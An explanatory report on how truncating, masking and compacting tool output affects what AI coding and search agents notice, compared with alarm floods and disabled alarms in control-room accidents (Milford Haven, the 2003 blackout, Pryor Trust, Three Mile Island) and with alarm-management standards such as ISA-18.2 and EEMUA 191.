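# How filtering tool output affects what AI agents notice: evidence from alarm management and agent experiments

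## Agents, tool output and control rooms

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a search engine or a database, to carry out a task over many steps. The model's only contact with the files, websites or machines it works on is through these tools. It reads the text that each tool returns (the tool output) and uses it to choose the next step. Developers often shorten this text before the model reads it, because long output costs money, takes up the limited space for text the model can read at once, and may distract the model. But shortening can remove the only line showing that something went wrong.

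Operators of refineries, chemical plants and power stations have faced a similar trade-off for decades. They sit in a control room, away from the equipment, and learn its condition from instruments, screens and alarms. They can miss an important alarm because too many others sound at the same time, or because someone has switched it off. These industries have accident reports and written standards on the problem, which makes them a useful but imperfect comparison for agents.

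### The agent loop

A language model on its own only writes text. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, describes the harness as the program around the model that turns its replies into actions. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a description of the available tools.
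2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a tool call, for example a request to list the files in a folder.
3. If the model has produced a tool call, the harness runs it and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt, and the cycle returns to step 2. It ends when the model writes a message to the user and calls no more tools.

The model can use only what is in that prompt and what it learned in training. The prompt must fit in the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can handle in one pass. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and use up the window.

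Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, put the same loop in symbols. At each step *t* the agent produces some reasoning *r* and one or more tool calls *a*, and receives an observation *o*, which is their word for tool output. The history *H* is the list of all these triplets so far. The model does not read *H* itself. It reads a context *C*, and its next move depends on that:

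(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ~ π(· | *C*ₜ₋₁), where *C*ₜ₋₁ = Render(*H*ₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model, and Render is the procedure that turns the history into text. A plain Render copies everything, while others drop or shorten parts. In Zhang and colleagues' runs with Qwen models, observations made up over 85% of the text by the time the agent finished, so the choice of Render affects most of what the agent reads. The notation doesn't show whether *o* is already a reduced version of what the tool produced.

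### Four places where someone shortens the text

Output can be filtered first in the tool itself. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) measured tool output in 600 published runs of coding agents, covering two harnesses and two models. The median output was 118 to 286 tokens, depending on the harness and model, and nine in ten outputs were below roughly 1,300. Few had been cut by the harness. Truncation notices appeared in just 0.92% of outputs, and one of the harnesses, SWE-agent, cuts only beyond 100,000 characters. Kumar attributes the short outputs to the design of the tools, which show a region of a file, run a particular test or list search results. The search tool in Zhang and colleagues' experiments similarly returns short extracts from the top results, and the agent has to open a page to read the rest. Kumar's medians may be somewhat low because the collection leaves out runs that hit their step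 limit, which would include those where an agent kept rereading an enormous log.

*Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from recordings of activity in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent's harness cut long results at a fixed length, whatever they contained. Over 720 runs, it cut 3,827 of 11,189 results. The results were in JSON, a structured text format that a program can read only if it is complete, and every cut left the JSON broken. The fields were listed in a fixed order, so the cut always removed the later ones. Among the cut results, one list of containers (isolated units of running software) reached the model in 4.7% of 742 calls, while another list in the same results reached it in 99.3%. The cuts were not due to a lack of space, since the largest prompt in all those runs filled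 only 5.75% of the context window.

Other harnesses shorten tool output in different ways. The template in *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) shows the first and last 5,000 characters of a long output and the number of characters omitted between them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness that saves the full text to a file and gives the model a 500-character preview and the file's location. The agent can then fetch the rest if it has a reason to.

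Agents also shorten the tool output they receive through the commands they write. People who work at a command line often send a program's output through `tail`, which prints only the last lines, and agents do the same. Harnesses encourage this. The shell tool reproduced in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) comes with a request to avoid commands that may produce very large outputs, and the Live-SWE-agent template recommends `head` and `tail`.

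Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, found a case where this habit hid a failure. They planted small bugs in pyflow, an open-source program whose instruction file for agents still named a test folder that had since moved. Agents fixed the bug, then checked their work with the documented test command, which ran no tests because the folder was gone. The shell would normally have reported a failure, but it reported success because the agents had piped the output through `tail`. In 19 of 40 runs with the outdated instruction, the first check by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 tested nothing. The harm was small in this case, since agents fixed the bug in nearly every run and Sonnet needed only about two extra tool calls.

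This case would get past a sensible safeguard elsewhere in the chain. The shell tool described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) passes on each command's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, and marks any nonzero code as an error. This makes the failure loud, meaning that it comes with an explicit error message. In the pyflow runs, such a tool would have received a zero and marked no error.

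The last place where tool output is curated is the conversation history, because text that the model has already read does not necessarily stay in its context. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, which is called compaction. Zhang and colleagues tested observation masking, which replaces each tool output with a short placeholder once it is no longer among the five most recent. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes a run in which the harness began shortening old material at turn 60 and cut the view of one result from 26,684 characters to 512, while keeping the full text saved. Shortening the history is gentler than the other kinds of curation in one respect, because the agent has already had a chance to use the full text. Zhang and colleagues also exempt outputs that contain an error, such as a network failure,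 from masking. The exemption does not cover quiet failures, where the tool returns well-formed but wrong or incomplete content, so these are masked like any other output.

Losses of this kind are hard to find afterwards. Sehgal and colleagues point out that the log of a run usually records only what reached the model, so a developer who searches the log for missing text will see no more than the agent did.

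### Situation awareness

Human-factors researchers usually describe what a person in charge of a complex system needs to know in terms of situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 account divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. *AI Awareness* (2025) calls this the de facto definition across domains. Endsley measured situation awareness in simulated air battles by interrupting the task and asking participants about their altitude, heading and weapons, and about the enemy.

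In the pyflow runs, for example, the output still included a line after `tail` showing that no tests had run. For an agent, level one is noticing that line. Level two is understanding that the fix is therefore still untested and that the instruction file is probably out of date. Level three is foreseeing that stopping now means handing over an untested fix, and that the next agent to follow the file will run into the same missing folder.

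Agents in the study mostly worked around the problem within a few calls, so they seem to have managed the first two levels, though sometimes late. None repaired the instruction file. They may have failed at level three, or they may have thought the file was not their responsibility, and it is hard to tell which from a record of tool calls.

Curation directly affects level one, since an agent cannot perceive a line that never enters its context. But an agent may also miss a line that is in its context, as the runs that needed several attempts suggest.

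*Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) explains that AI safety researchers also use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of itself and of whether someone is testing it. The term does not have that meaning here.

### The operator's position

A large process plant produces thousands of measurements of pressure, temperature, level and flow. The control-room operator has a few screens, each showing part of the plant. *Control room design* (Brazier, 2019) describes the operator's job as detecting deviations early, diagnosing their causes reliably and responding promptly. Nobody can do that by watching every number, so the control system raises an alarm when a measurement crosses a preset point. An alarm signals an abnormal condition that needs a timely response.

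The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) draws on EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide, to describe the purpose of an alarm system, which is to direct the operator's attention to conditions that need assessment or action. Alarms are one of several layers of protection. Automatic control handles ordinary variation. If that fails, an alarm gives the operator time to correct the problem before an automatic trip shuts equipment down. Avoiding a trip is useful because a restart is often slow and expensive. Some hazards have no automatic trip, which makes the operator the last layer of protection.

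*Alarm Management* (2022), a bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), describes how operators miss or ignore important alarms during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. Some of these are nuisance alarms, such as those that require no action or that switch on and off rapidly.

An agent facing pages of tool output is clearly in a similar position, but there are two differences. First, an alarm interrupts the operator, whereas an agent mostly receives answers to its own requests and may never learn about a component it doesn't ask about. Second, alarms are added on top of the measurements, so an operator whose pressure alarm is off can still look at the pressure. The Energy Institute stresses that alarms are just one input to situation awareness. When a harness cuts a tool result, the reading itself is missing, which is closer to a blank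 patch on the operator's screen than to a silenced alarm. The nearest thing an agent has to an alarm is an attached warning, a note added to a tool result when the result breaks an expected pattern.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Four terms from the study of detection apply to operators, agents and automatic warnings. Suppose some tool results contain an error that matters to the task. A hit is an error that the detector (the agent, or a program that checks the agent's tool results) catches, and a miss is one that it doesn't catch. A false alarm is a reaction to a result with nothing wrong in it. The base rate is the share of results that contain an error. A nuisance alarm isn't necessarily a false alarm, because it can report a real condition that requires nothing from the operator.

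The base rate matters more than people tend to expect. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of errors the detector catches and *f* the share of sound results it wrongly flags, then the chance that a given warning is right is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Sehgal and colleagues provide a rough stand-in for a realistic *b*. When they replayed 864 recorded results through their harness's cutting rule, it affected only 2.5% of calls. That is far below the one-third in the 720 runs, so a base rate measured on one collection of calls should not be applied to another. If 2.5% of results contained an error, 1,000 results would include 25 with errors and 975 sound ones. A hypothetical detector that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 4% of sound results would correctly flag 20 results and wrongly flag 39. About one warning in three would be right, so an agent would have some reason to learn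 to disregard the warnings.

The result is different for calls that list running processes, half of which broke in the same replay. With the same detector, 1,000 such calls would yield 400 correct warnings and 20 false ones, so 95% of the warnings would be right. Whether warnings are worth reading therefore depends a good deal on which calls they are added to.

An agent can miss an error either because the text it received did not contain the error or because the agent overlooked it. Three views on tool output have developed from these two possibilities.

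- **Cut the output:** developers should shorten tool output before the agent reads it, because most of it is irrelevant to the task and draws attention away from the rest.
- **Leave it whole:** the agent should receive everything, because nobody upstream can know which line will turn out to matter.
- **Mark and warn:** a harness may cut, provided that it states what it removed and how to get it back, and attaches a warning to results that look wrong.

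Their disagreement is largely factual. It concerns whether agents miss errors more often because filtering removed the evidence or because they had the evidence and did not pick it out.

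## Control-room accidents with too many alarms, and with too few

Accident investigators have long had to work out whether operators lacked evidence of a problem or overlooked it, and their reports describe both. At the Milford Haven refinery in 1994, operators missed a warning among hundreds of others. Operators received no alarms in Ohio in 2003, because the alarm software had failed, or in Oklahoma in 2018, because a driller had switched the alarms off. In all these accidents, people also misread things they did see, and it isn't obvious that more or less information would have prevented that.

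### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The refinery lost the unit that distils crude oil, and staff shut down all the units that depended on it except the fluid catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. They tried to keep the cracker running, but some five hours later it released about 20 tonnes of flammable liquid and vapour, which exploded.

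The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated and reported in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that a control valve on the outlet of one vessel was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept feeding liquid into the vessel until it was full. The liquid then left by the only other route, the pressure relief system, which leads to the flare (a tall burner for waste gas). A drum before the flare is supposed to catch any liquid, but so much arrived that liquid passed through the drum into its outlet pipe, and the pipe broke. Marsh (2020) reports in *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* that 26 people were injured and losses came to $154 million. Nobody died, which Marsh attributes to how few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon.

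The operators could have detected the blockage even without an accurate valve display by comparing flows, since a vessel that takes in liquid and releases none must be filling up. But the control screens had no overview that showed both flows together. Someone would have had to collect the figures from separate screens and calculate the difference during the emergency.

HSE's investigators counted about 2,040 alarms in the control system, 87% of them high priority, so the priority label did little to help an operator choose between them. Incoming alarms appeared on a summary page with room for about 20, and each new one pushed an older one off.

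In the last 10.7 minutes before the explosion at Milford Haven, two operators received 275 alarms, or about 257 per ten minutes. exida, a consultancy that sells alarm-management services, gives ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood, and the rate at Milford Haven was nearly 26 times that. If the operators had shared the work evenly, each would have had less than five seconds per alarm. New alarms would have replaced everything on the summary page about every 47 seconds.

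At 12.56, about 25 minutes before the explosion, the system raised an alarm for the flare drum that might have saved the plant, but there is no evidence that anyone saw it. The figure of 47 seconds does not apply to this alarm, which came well before the final burst, and how long it stayed on the page is uncertain. The system had overwritten four of the 16 alarm journals, so investigators had an incomplete record of that morning, as a developer does when the log of an agent's run omits the text that the harness cut.

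Milford Haven partly supports cutting the information that operators or agents receive. With fewer alarms, an operator would have had a better chance of noticing the one for the drum. Marsh therefore recommends that a plant limit its alarms to a number the operator can effectively monitor. But cutting alarms would not have corrected the valve display or supplied the overview that the operators lacked.

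### The North American blackout, 2003

On 14 August 2003 a power cut spread from Ohio through the north-eastern United States and into Canada. The Register (2004) reported that 50 million people lost electricity, and that the official investigation's list of direct causes included a "silent failure" of an alarm system belonging to FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company.

FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software stopped working shortly after 2.14 pm. The network was still secure then, though without much margin. At 3.05 pm the company lost a major transmission line, and others followed as they touched overgrown trees. By about 3.46 pm, FirstEnergy and its neighbours had begun to realise that the system was in danger. The only remedy left was to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and it may have been too late even for that. Nobody disconnected the demand,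 and at 4.06 pm the loss of one more line set off the cascade.

The operators had therefore been without alarms for about 50 minutes when the first of these lines failed, and for nearly two hours by the time of the cascade. They took the silence to mean that the network was normal. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's reliability body, found in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the alarm software had no diagnostics that would have revealed its own failure. At least 40 minutes passed before the support staff noticed the failure, and they did not tell the operators. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found in *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* that FirstEnergy had no procedures for keeping operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked.

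Silence from an alarm system can mean that nothing is wrong or that the system is dead. Which is likelier depends on how often alarms usually arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that a working system raises ten alarms an hour at random moments, and that the chance of its having died is one in a thousand. A working system would stay silent for 50 minutes with probability *e*^(−10 × 50/60), or about 0.00024, whereas a dead one is always silent. After 50 silent minutes, the chance that the system is dead is

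0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.00024) ≈ 0.81

In a control room that busy, a long silence should worry people more than an alarm. If a working system raises only one alarm every five hours, the same 50 minutes of silence leaves the chance that the alarms have failed at about one in 850, and nobody would be suspicious. Operators can check the readings by hand, but they have no particular reason to unless they know the alarms have failed.

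Agents face the same ambiguity whenever a search returns no matches or a check returns no errors. In the pyflow runs, the test command reported success after running no tests, which put the agents in much the same position as FirstEnergy's operators.

The regional grid coordinator, MISO, had a second check on the network, a program called a state estimator that works out the condition of a whole network from a limited set of measurements. Bad input data and human error made it unusable for most of the time between 12.15 pm and 3.34 pm, so MISO could not tell FirstEnergy how vulnerable its network was.

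Some evidence did reach FirstEnergy by telephone. At 3.36 pm an operator at the Perry nuclear plant rang its control centre to ask about voltage spikes. Six minutes later the plant rang again to say that the spikes were continuing and that the turbine was close to the point where the operator would shut it down. The callers had their own instruments, so the broken software could not block their reports. The calls came within ten minutes of when FirstEnergy and its neighbours began to grasp the danger. The calls alone shouldn't get the credit for that, but they show the value of a source of information that doesn't pass through the same software as everything else.

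### Pryor Trust, 2018

FirstEnergy's operators did not know their alarms had failed, whereas the drillers at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma had turned theirs off.

Drillers fill a well with a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight keeps gas in the surrounding rock. If gas enters anyway, it pushes mud out at the top, and the volume in the tanks that receive the mud rises. A driller who notices the rise can close the blowout preventer, a stack of devices at the wellhead that seals the well. On 21 January 2018, the mud in Pryor Trust Well 1H-9 was too light, and gas was getting in. *Gas Well Blowout and Fire at Pryor Trust Well 1H-9* (2019), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructs what followed.

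At 6.30 pm the driller on duty disabled the whole alarm system, both the horn and the visual signals. The day driller turned it on at 6.42 the next morning and off again 20 seconds later. At 8.36 am the well blew out and caught fire, killing five people in the driller's cabin.

The CSB used data from the alarm system's supplier to work out which alarms would have sounded if the system had been on. The supplier warned that it had never compiled such a record and had not validated the process, so the details may be wrong.

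| Period | Work under way | Alarms that would have sounded |
|---|---|---|
| 6.45 pm to 10.30 pm | Pulling pipe from the horizontal part of the well | Several, none of them a sign of the gas |
| 10.30 pm to 1.10 am | Circulating mud | Mostly irrelevant, with some true warnings about flow and mud volume |
| 1.10 am to 4.50 am | Pulling pipe from the vertical part | Several, none of them a sign of the gas |
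| 4.50 am to 7.50 am | Work on the rig floor and a change of shift | Several, none of them a sign of the gas |
| 7.50 am to 8.36 am | Testing new equipment in the well | Almost all true warnings |

So for about ten and a half of the 14 hours, no alarm would have helped detect the gas, because the alarms were set for drilling and the crew was doing other work. It is not known why the drillers turned the system off, but CSB thinks it plausible that they regarded the alarms as a nuisance when they weren't drilling. The 20 seconds on the Monday morning fit that explanation, since irrelevant alarms would have been beeping the whole time.

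CSB's report is mixed on whether leaving the alarms on would have saved the crew. Its narrative of the last hour states that critical alarms would have gone off, warning of gas in the well. Its analysis of the alarm system concludes that the system, as it stood, would not have been effective in alerting the driller to the blowout. Both can be true, because the alarms would have sounded after a night in which the horn had rarely signalled anything important.

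One of them would also have been hard to recognise as new. The alarm for a gain in the mud tanks beeped continuously for as long as the reading stayed above its limit. It would already have been sounding at 7.53 am, because the crew had moved 20 barrels of mud between tanks an hour earlier. The beeping would have continued unchanged when mud from the well began to add to the reading at 7.57. The alarm would not have pointed clearly to the well until after the driller reset the counter at 8.09, which left 27 minutes.

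The readings were still available with the alarms off. Between 4.51 and 6.07 am, the tank in use gained 31 barrels, and nobody noticed. That tank had alarms for being nearly full or nearly empty but none for an unexpected gain, so the gain would not have set off an alarm even if the system had been working. Between 7.57 and 8.35 am, the main mud tanks gained 107 barrels, about 17,000 litres. The figure would have been on a monitor in front of the driller. The CSB could not establish whether the driller saw it.

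The crew saw other signs and explained them away. While pulling pipe, the night driller compared the volume of mud going into the well with the volume of pipe coming out. If one batch looked wrong but the next looked about right, the driller carried on. The small discrepancies added up to 20 barrels, a clear sign of gas. The electronic form had a column for the running total, but the driller had no formal training on the form and did not use the column. In the morning, the rig manager looked at a pressure gauge that read zero and gave a thumbs-up. The gauge's scale ran to 10,000 pounds per square inch, so it may not have registered a low pressure. A worker then told the driller that mud was coming over the top of the equipment. One of the crew later told CSB that they had expected this because a rubber seal was not in place.

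Drilling crews elsewhere have just as much reason to turn off their alarms. A 2017 conference paper that CSB quotes reported between 6,000 and more than 50,000 driller alarms a week on modern offshore rigs. The upper figure is about five a minute, day and night. CSB's remedy was to match the active alarms to the work under way, so that a driller pulling pipe would not hear alarms meant for drilling. The supplier, Pason, already had an add-on that did this, and CSB accepted it in January 2020, according to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025) covers new guidelines from the drilling contractors' association, which include advice on the same approach.

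This remedy also removes alarms. The drillers had removed all of them for every kind of work, whereas a designer who reviews them in advance can remove only those that are meaningless during a particular operation. Pryor Trust is therefore some evidence that people with no selective way to reduce noise will remove every alarm, but it is poor evidence against filtering itself.

### Three Mile Island, 1979

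During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators faced a flood of alarms but lacked a measurement they needed. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the valve's light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The operators believed that the valve had closed. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account from a local watchdog group, estimates that the reactor lost about 32,000 gallons of coolant in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of the system's capacity. If the operators had known about the leak, they could have stopped it by closing a backup valve.

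More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes of the Three Mile Island accident, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission on the accident that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Operators had learned to treat a panel full of lit alarms as normal, which is little better than mistaking a silent panel for a normal one.

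Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator noticed that the emergency pumps were running but missed two lights showing that valves were closed on the lines the pumps fed. A maintenance tag covered one light. Nobody knows why the operator missed the other.

### Not shown, not noticed, or misread

| Accident | Not shown | Shown but apparently not noticed | Noticed but misread |
|---|---|---|---|
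| Milford Haven | The valve's true position; the balance of flows | The flare-drum alarm | The display of an open valve |
| 2003 blackout | Alarms for the failed lines; the failure of the alarm software | No clear case | The absence of alarms |
| Pryor Trust | All alarms; any alarm for a gain in the smaller tank | The 31-barrel gain, and possibly the 107-barrel gain | The zero on the gauge; the mud coming over the top |
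| Three Mile Island | The relief valve's true position; the light under the tag | The second light | The light that showed only a command to close |

Some entries could go in a different column. For example, the flare-drum alarm did appear on a screen, but later alarms may have pushed it off before anyone looked. An operator who looked too late would have missed it, just as if it had never appeared.

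Both valve displays misled people by showing something other than the state of the valve. Neither showing operators the displays' complete output nor trimming it would have helped. Software tools can have the same flaw. A tool that returns "message sent" as soon as it queues a message is reporting the command, not the outcome, and an agent that reads the full result will still be wrong if the message never leaves. The natural protection is a second, independent reading. CSB recommends one for the pressure check at Pryor Trust, where the crew could have confirmed that no mud was flowing before trusting a gauge that read zero.

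Missing information also contributed to the misreadings. FirstEnergy's operators believed their alarms were working, so the conclusion they drew from the absence of alarms was sensible, as was the conclusion the operators at Three Mile Island drew from the light. These were errors of comprehension, the second of Endsley's levels, but better reasoning alone might not have prevented them.

### The limits of accident reports

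Accident reports cannot establish how dangerous alarm floods are, because they leave out the upsets in which the operator picked out the right alarm and shut the plant down safely. Suppose that 1,000 serious upsets lead to ten accidents, and that nine of the ten involved an alarm flood. If 900 of the 1,000 upsets involved a flood, the accident rate is the same 1% with a flood (nine in 900) as without one (one in 100). Investigations of the ten accidents would not reveal that 900 upsets involved floods. Disabled alarms present the same problem, because nobody knows how many drillers have turned off their alarms and finished the shift without trouble.

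Even a real difference between the two rates would be hard to interpret. A severe upset sets off more alarms and is also more likely to end in an explosion, whatever the operators see. Some of the association between alarm floods and accidents must come from the severity of the upset, and four case histories can't show how much.

Each accident had several causes. At Milford Haven, Marsh lists a flare-drum pump-out system that the refinery had altered years earlier to save hydrocarbons, and a pipe weakened by corrosion. With the original pumps or a sound pipe, the same flood of alarms might have done no serious harm. The rig crew at Pryor Trust had done only two of the 27 flow checks that company policy required on its last two wells. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the drilling contractor, Patterson-UTI, did not accept all of CSB's findings. NERC refused to treat "the alarm processor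 failed" as a cause of the blackout and traced the causes to the decisions of people and organisations, arguing that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island similarly accepted "operator error" as true but did not consider it fundamental.

Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. CSB could go through the night's alarms and mark which ones were true because it knew that the well had blown out, while the driller had to judge each alarm as it came. Often the person who could explain what they saw is dead. The day driller at Pryor Trust was among the five killed, which is partly why the 107-barrel gain is still marked "possibly" in the table.

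The reports establish that each of these failures can happen, and by what steps. Finding out how often they happen, and whether showing operators less or more would have prevented them, requires a comparison that no one can run on a refinery. A developer can easily run one on an agent by giving the same model the same task a hundred times, with the crucial line present in half the runs and missing from the rest, and counting the successes as well as the failures.

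## What the alarm standards require

The process industries based their alarm rules on accident reports, a survey of working plants and the experience of the engineers on their committees, without experiments of that kind. The rules limit how many alarms reach an operator and who may remove an alarm.

### Three documents with a common origin

In the years after Milford Haven, *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reported the results of a survey the two had done for HSE on how chemical and power plants managed their alarms. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), which represents companies that run industrial sites, published the first edition of its guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) describes the guide as based substantially on the HSE work.

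The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed in 2009 with a formal standard, ISA-18.2. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published an international version, IEC 62682, in 2014. The two chairs of ISA's committee also led the IEC work, and ISA used the IEC text as the starting point for its 2016 edition. Agreement among the three documents on a number therefore provides little independent confirmation of it.

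The current edition of EEMUA's *Alarm systems* is the fourth (2024), which replaced the 2013 one. IEC 62682 is in its second edition, which IEC (2022) expects to leave unchanged until 2027. Catalogues disagree about whether the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (ISA, 2016), is still current. The American National Standards Institute's store marks it as historical but lists no successor. A Norwegian catalogue mentions a new edition without a date, and one reseller still offers the 2016 text as the latest. ISA has announced work on a third edition, so a replacement has probably appeared.

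Companies can't easily ignore these documents. Slaugenhaupt notes in *Should there be fewer alarms, more alarms, or just the right number?* that US regulators and accident investigators use ISA-18.2 as a benchmark. In Britain, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lists the British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice, though it cites the 2015 text and the third edition of EEMUA 191, both now out of date.

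### What counts as an alarm

ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as an indication to the operator of an equipment malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. The response requirement excludes many signals, because even an interesting signal should not be an alarm if nobody can state what the operator should do about it.

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001), guidance for offshore oil and gas installations, specifies where to send signals that don't qualify as alarms. A status change that never requires a response is an event and belongs in the log, while a fault that only a technician can repair goes to the technician.

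The boundary is not entirely firm. The Directorate counts merely taking note of something as a response, and almost any signal could pass that test. Slaugenhaupt gives the example of a pressure sensor whose electronics are wearing out. Maintenance would handle the repair, but the operator may need to switch to a backup reading immediately if the pressure is critical. Whether it is critical can change from one stage of a batch to the next.

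### The lifecycle

The standards treat alarm management as a cycle of ten stages. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, sets them out. The first stage is a written philosophy, which states what alarms are for at the site, how engineers assign priorities, and who is responsible for what. In the second stage, identification, engineers collect possible alarms from hazard studies and plant drawings. An existing plant already has a database of alarms, but often no record of why each one was added.

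In rationalisation, a team reviews each candidate alarm and decides whether it should exist. Detailed design specifies settings and displays for the alarms that are kept, and implementation puts them into service, which includes training the operators. Operation and maintenance follow. Monitoring compares the system's performance with the targets, and the results are used in further rationalisation. Two further stages apply throughout. Management of change requires each alteration to be approved and recorded, and periodic audits check that people are following the alarm philosophy.

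The cycle exists because alarm systems get worse if nobody maintains them. Adding an alarm in a computerised control room takes almost no effort or money. Slaugenhaupt points out that each alarm on the old panels took both, so people needed a reason to add one.

### Rationalising one alarm

Take a made-up example, a separator on an oil platform, which is a vessel that splits the flow from the wells into oil, gas and water. If the liquid reaches 85% of the vessel's height, an automatic trip stops production. Someone proposes an alarm for high level. The team might record the following:

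| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What causes it? | The outlet valve has stuck, or the outlet pump has failed |
| What happens if nobody responds? | The level reaches 85% and production stops |
| What should the operator do? | Open the bypass around the valve or start the spare pump; if neither works, reduce the inflow |
| How long is there? | 15 minutes, if the alarm is set at 70% |
| What priority? | Medium |

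The time depends on the setting. If the level rises at *r* percentage points a minute and the operator needs *T* minutes to diagnose the fault, act and see the level turn, the alarm must come no later than

alarm level = trip level − *r* × *T*

If the level rises one percentage point a minute and the response takes ten minutes, the alarm must sound by 85 − 10 = 75%. Setting it at 70% leaves five minutes to spare. Setting it at 60% would add ten more, but if the level sometimes reaches 62% in normal operation, the alarm would keep sounding when no response is needed.

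An alarm's priority depends on how bad the consequence is and how soon it arrives. Here the consequence is expensive but not dangerous, and there are 15 minutes to prevent it. In *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, VanCamp (2016) warns teams against basing priority on what might go wrong after that, such as the trip also failing and a person then making a mistake. That reasoning makes nearly every alarm critical, which is one way a plant can end up with 87% of its alarms rated high priority, the share at Milford Haven.

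The team would also check related alarms. A failed pump has its own alarm, which identifies the cause, so a low-flow alarm that always follows it adds no information. An alarm set at 85% sounds when the trip is already acting, too late for the operator to prevent it, so it doesn't warrant a high priority. The routine start of a pump is an event, not an alarm.

In a full review of this kind, a facilitator and experts from several disciplines go through thousands of alarms, so many plants begin with the few that sound most often. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, one of which sounded 921 times in a week. Staff removed a quarter of the alarms and changed another 15%. The number of alarms that were permanently on fell from 30 to eight, but the average alarm rate fell by only 26%, from about one a minute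 to more than seven every ten minutes.

Rationalisation also assumes that competent people can agree on which alarms deserve a response. Atkinson tested something close to this by having qualified operators work through identical 90-minute simulator scenarios and classify every alarm as action, check, noted, little use or nuisance. Atkinson measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the ratings are no more consistent than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.67 even for tentative conclusions. Alpha was 0.175 for 13 operators rating 28 alarms, and 0.196 for six operators rating 23. All 13 operators agreed on only one of the 28 alarms. On another, five chose action, three check, four noted and one nuisance.

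The questionnaire caused some of this disagreement, because its categories overlap (anyone who acts on an alarm has also noted it) and the operators weren't trained to use it. A team that debates until it agrees on a written reason may do better than people filling in forms alone. But these operators did the same job at the same plant, saw the same alarms in the same order, and still disagreed, so it would be rash to let any one of them decide which alarms the others may see.

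### Removing alarms, and the safeguards

Even a justified alarm is sometimes useless, and the standards allow several ways to suppress it. These methods differ in who decides to suppress the alarm and in what can go wrong.

Deadbands and delays reduce repeated alarms from readings that hover around a limit. With a limit of 70% and a deadband of two points, the separator alarm starts at 70% but doesn't clear until the level falls below 68%, so a level that wobbles between 69.5% and 70.5% produces one alarm instead of dozens. A delay holds the alarm back until the reading has stayed past its limit for, say, ten seconds. A deadband that is too wide leaves the alarm on long after the problem has gone, and a delay leaves the operator less time to respond. The Directorate wants engineers to document the limits, the reasons for any change and the authorisation each change needs.

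State-based suppression switches alarms off according to what the plant is doing. Slaugenhaupt describes a compressor that supplies air to a dozen or more devices. If its motor fails, the compressor's alarm indicates the cause, and the control system can suppress the alarms from the devices that have lost their air. The Directorate applies the same idea to an emergency shutdown, when the operator expects stopped pumps and low pressures but not a valve that fails to close. Only the valve should then raise an alarm. CSB's remedy for Pryor Trust, matching alarms to the work under way, is also a form of state-based suppression.

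A suppression rule may be wrong about the state of the plant, so the Directorate requires an alarm to stay on when its suppression would depend on an unreliable signal. It also recommends an alarm when an expected alarm does not occur, and requires alarms for faults in the alarm system itself. Alarms for such faults could have helped FirstEnergy's control room.

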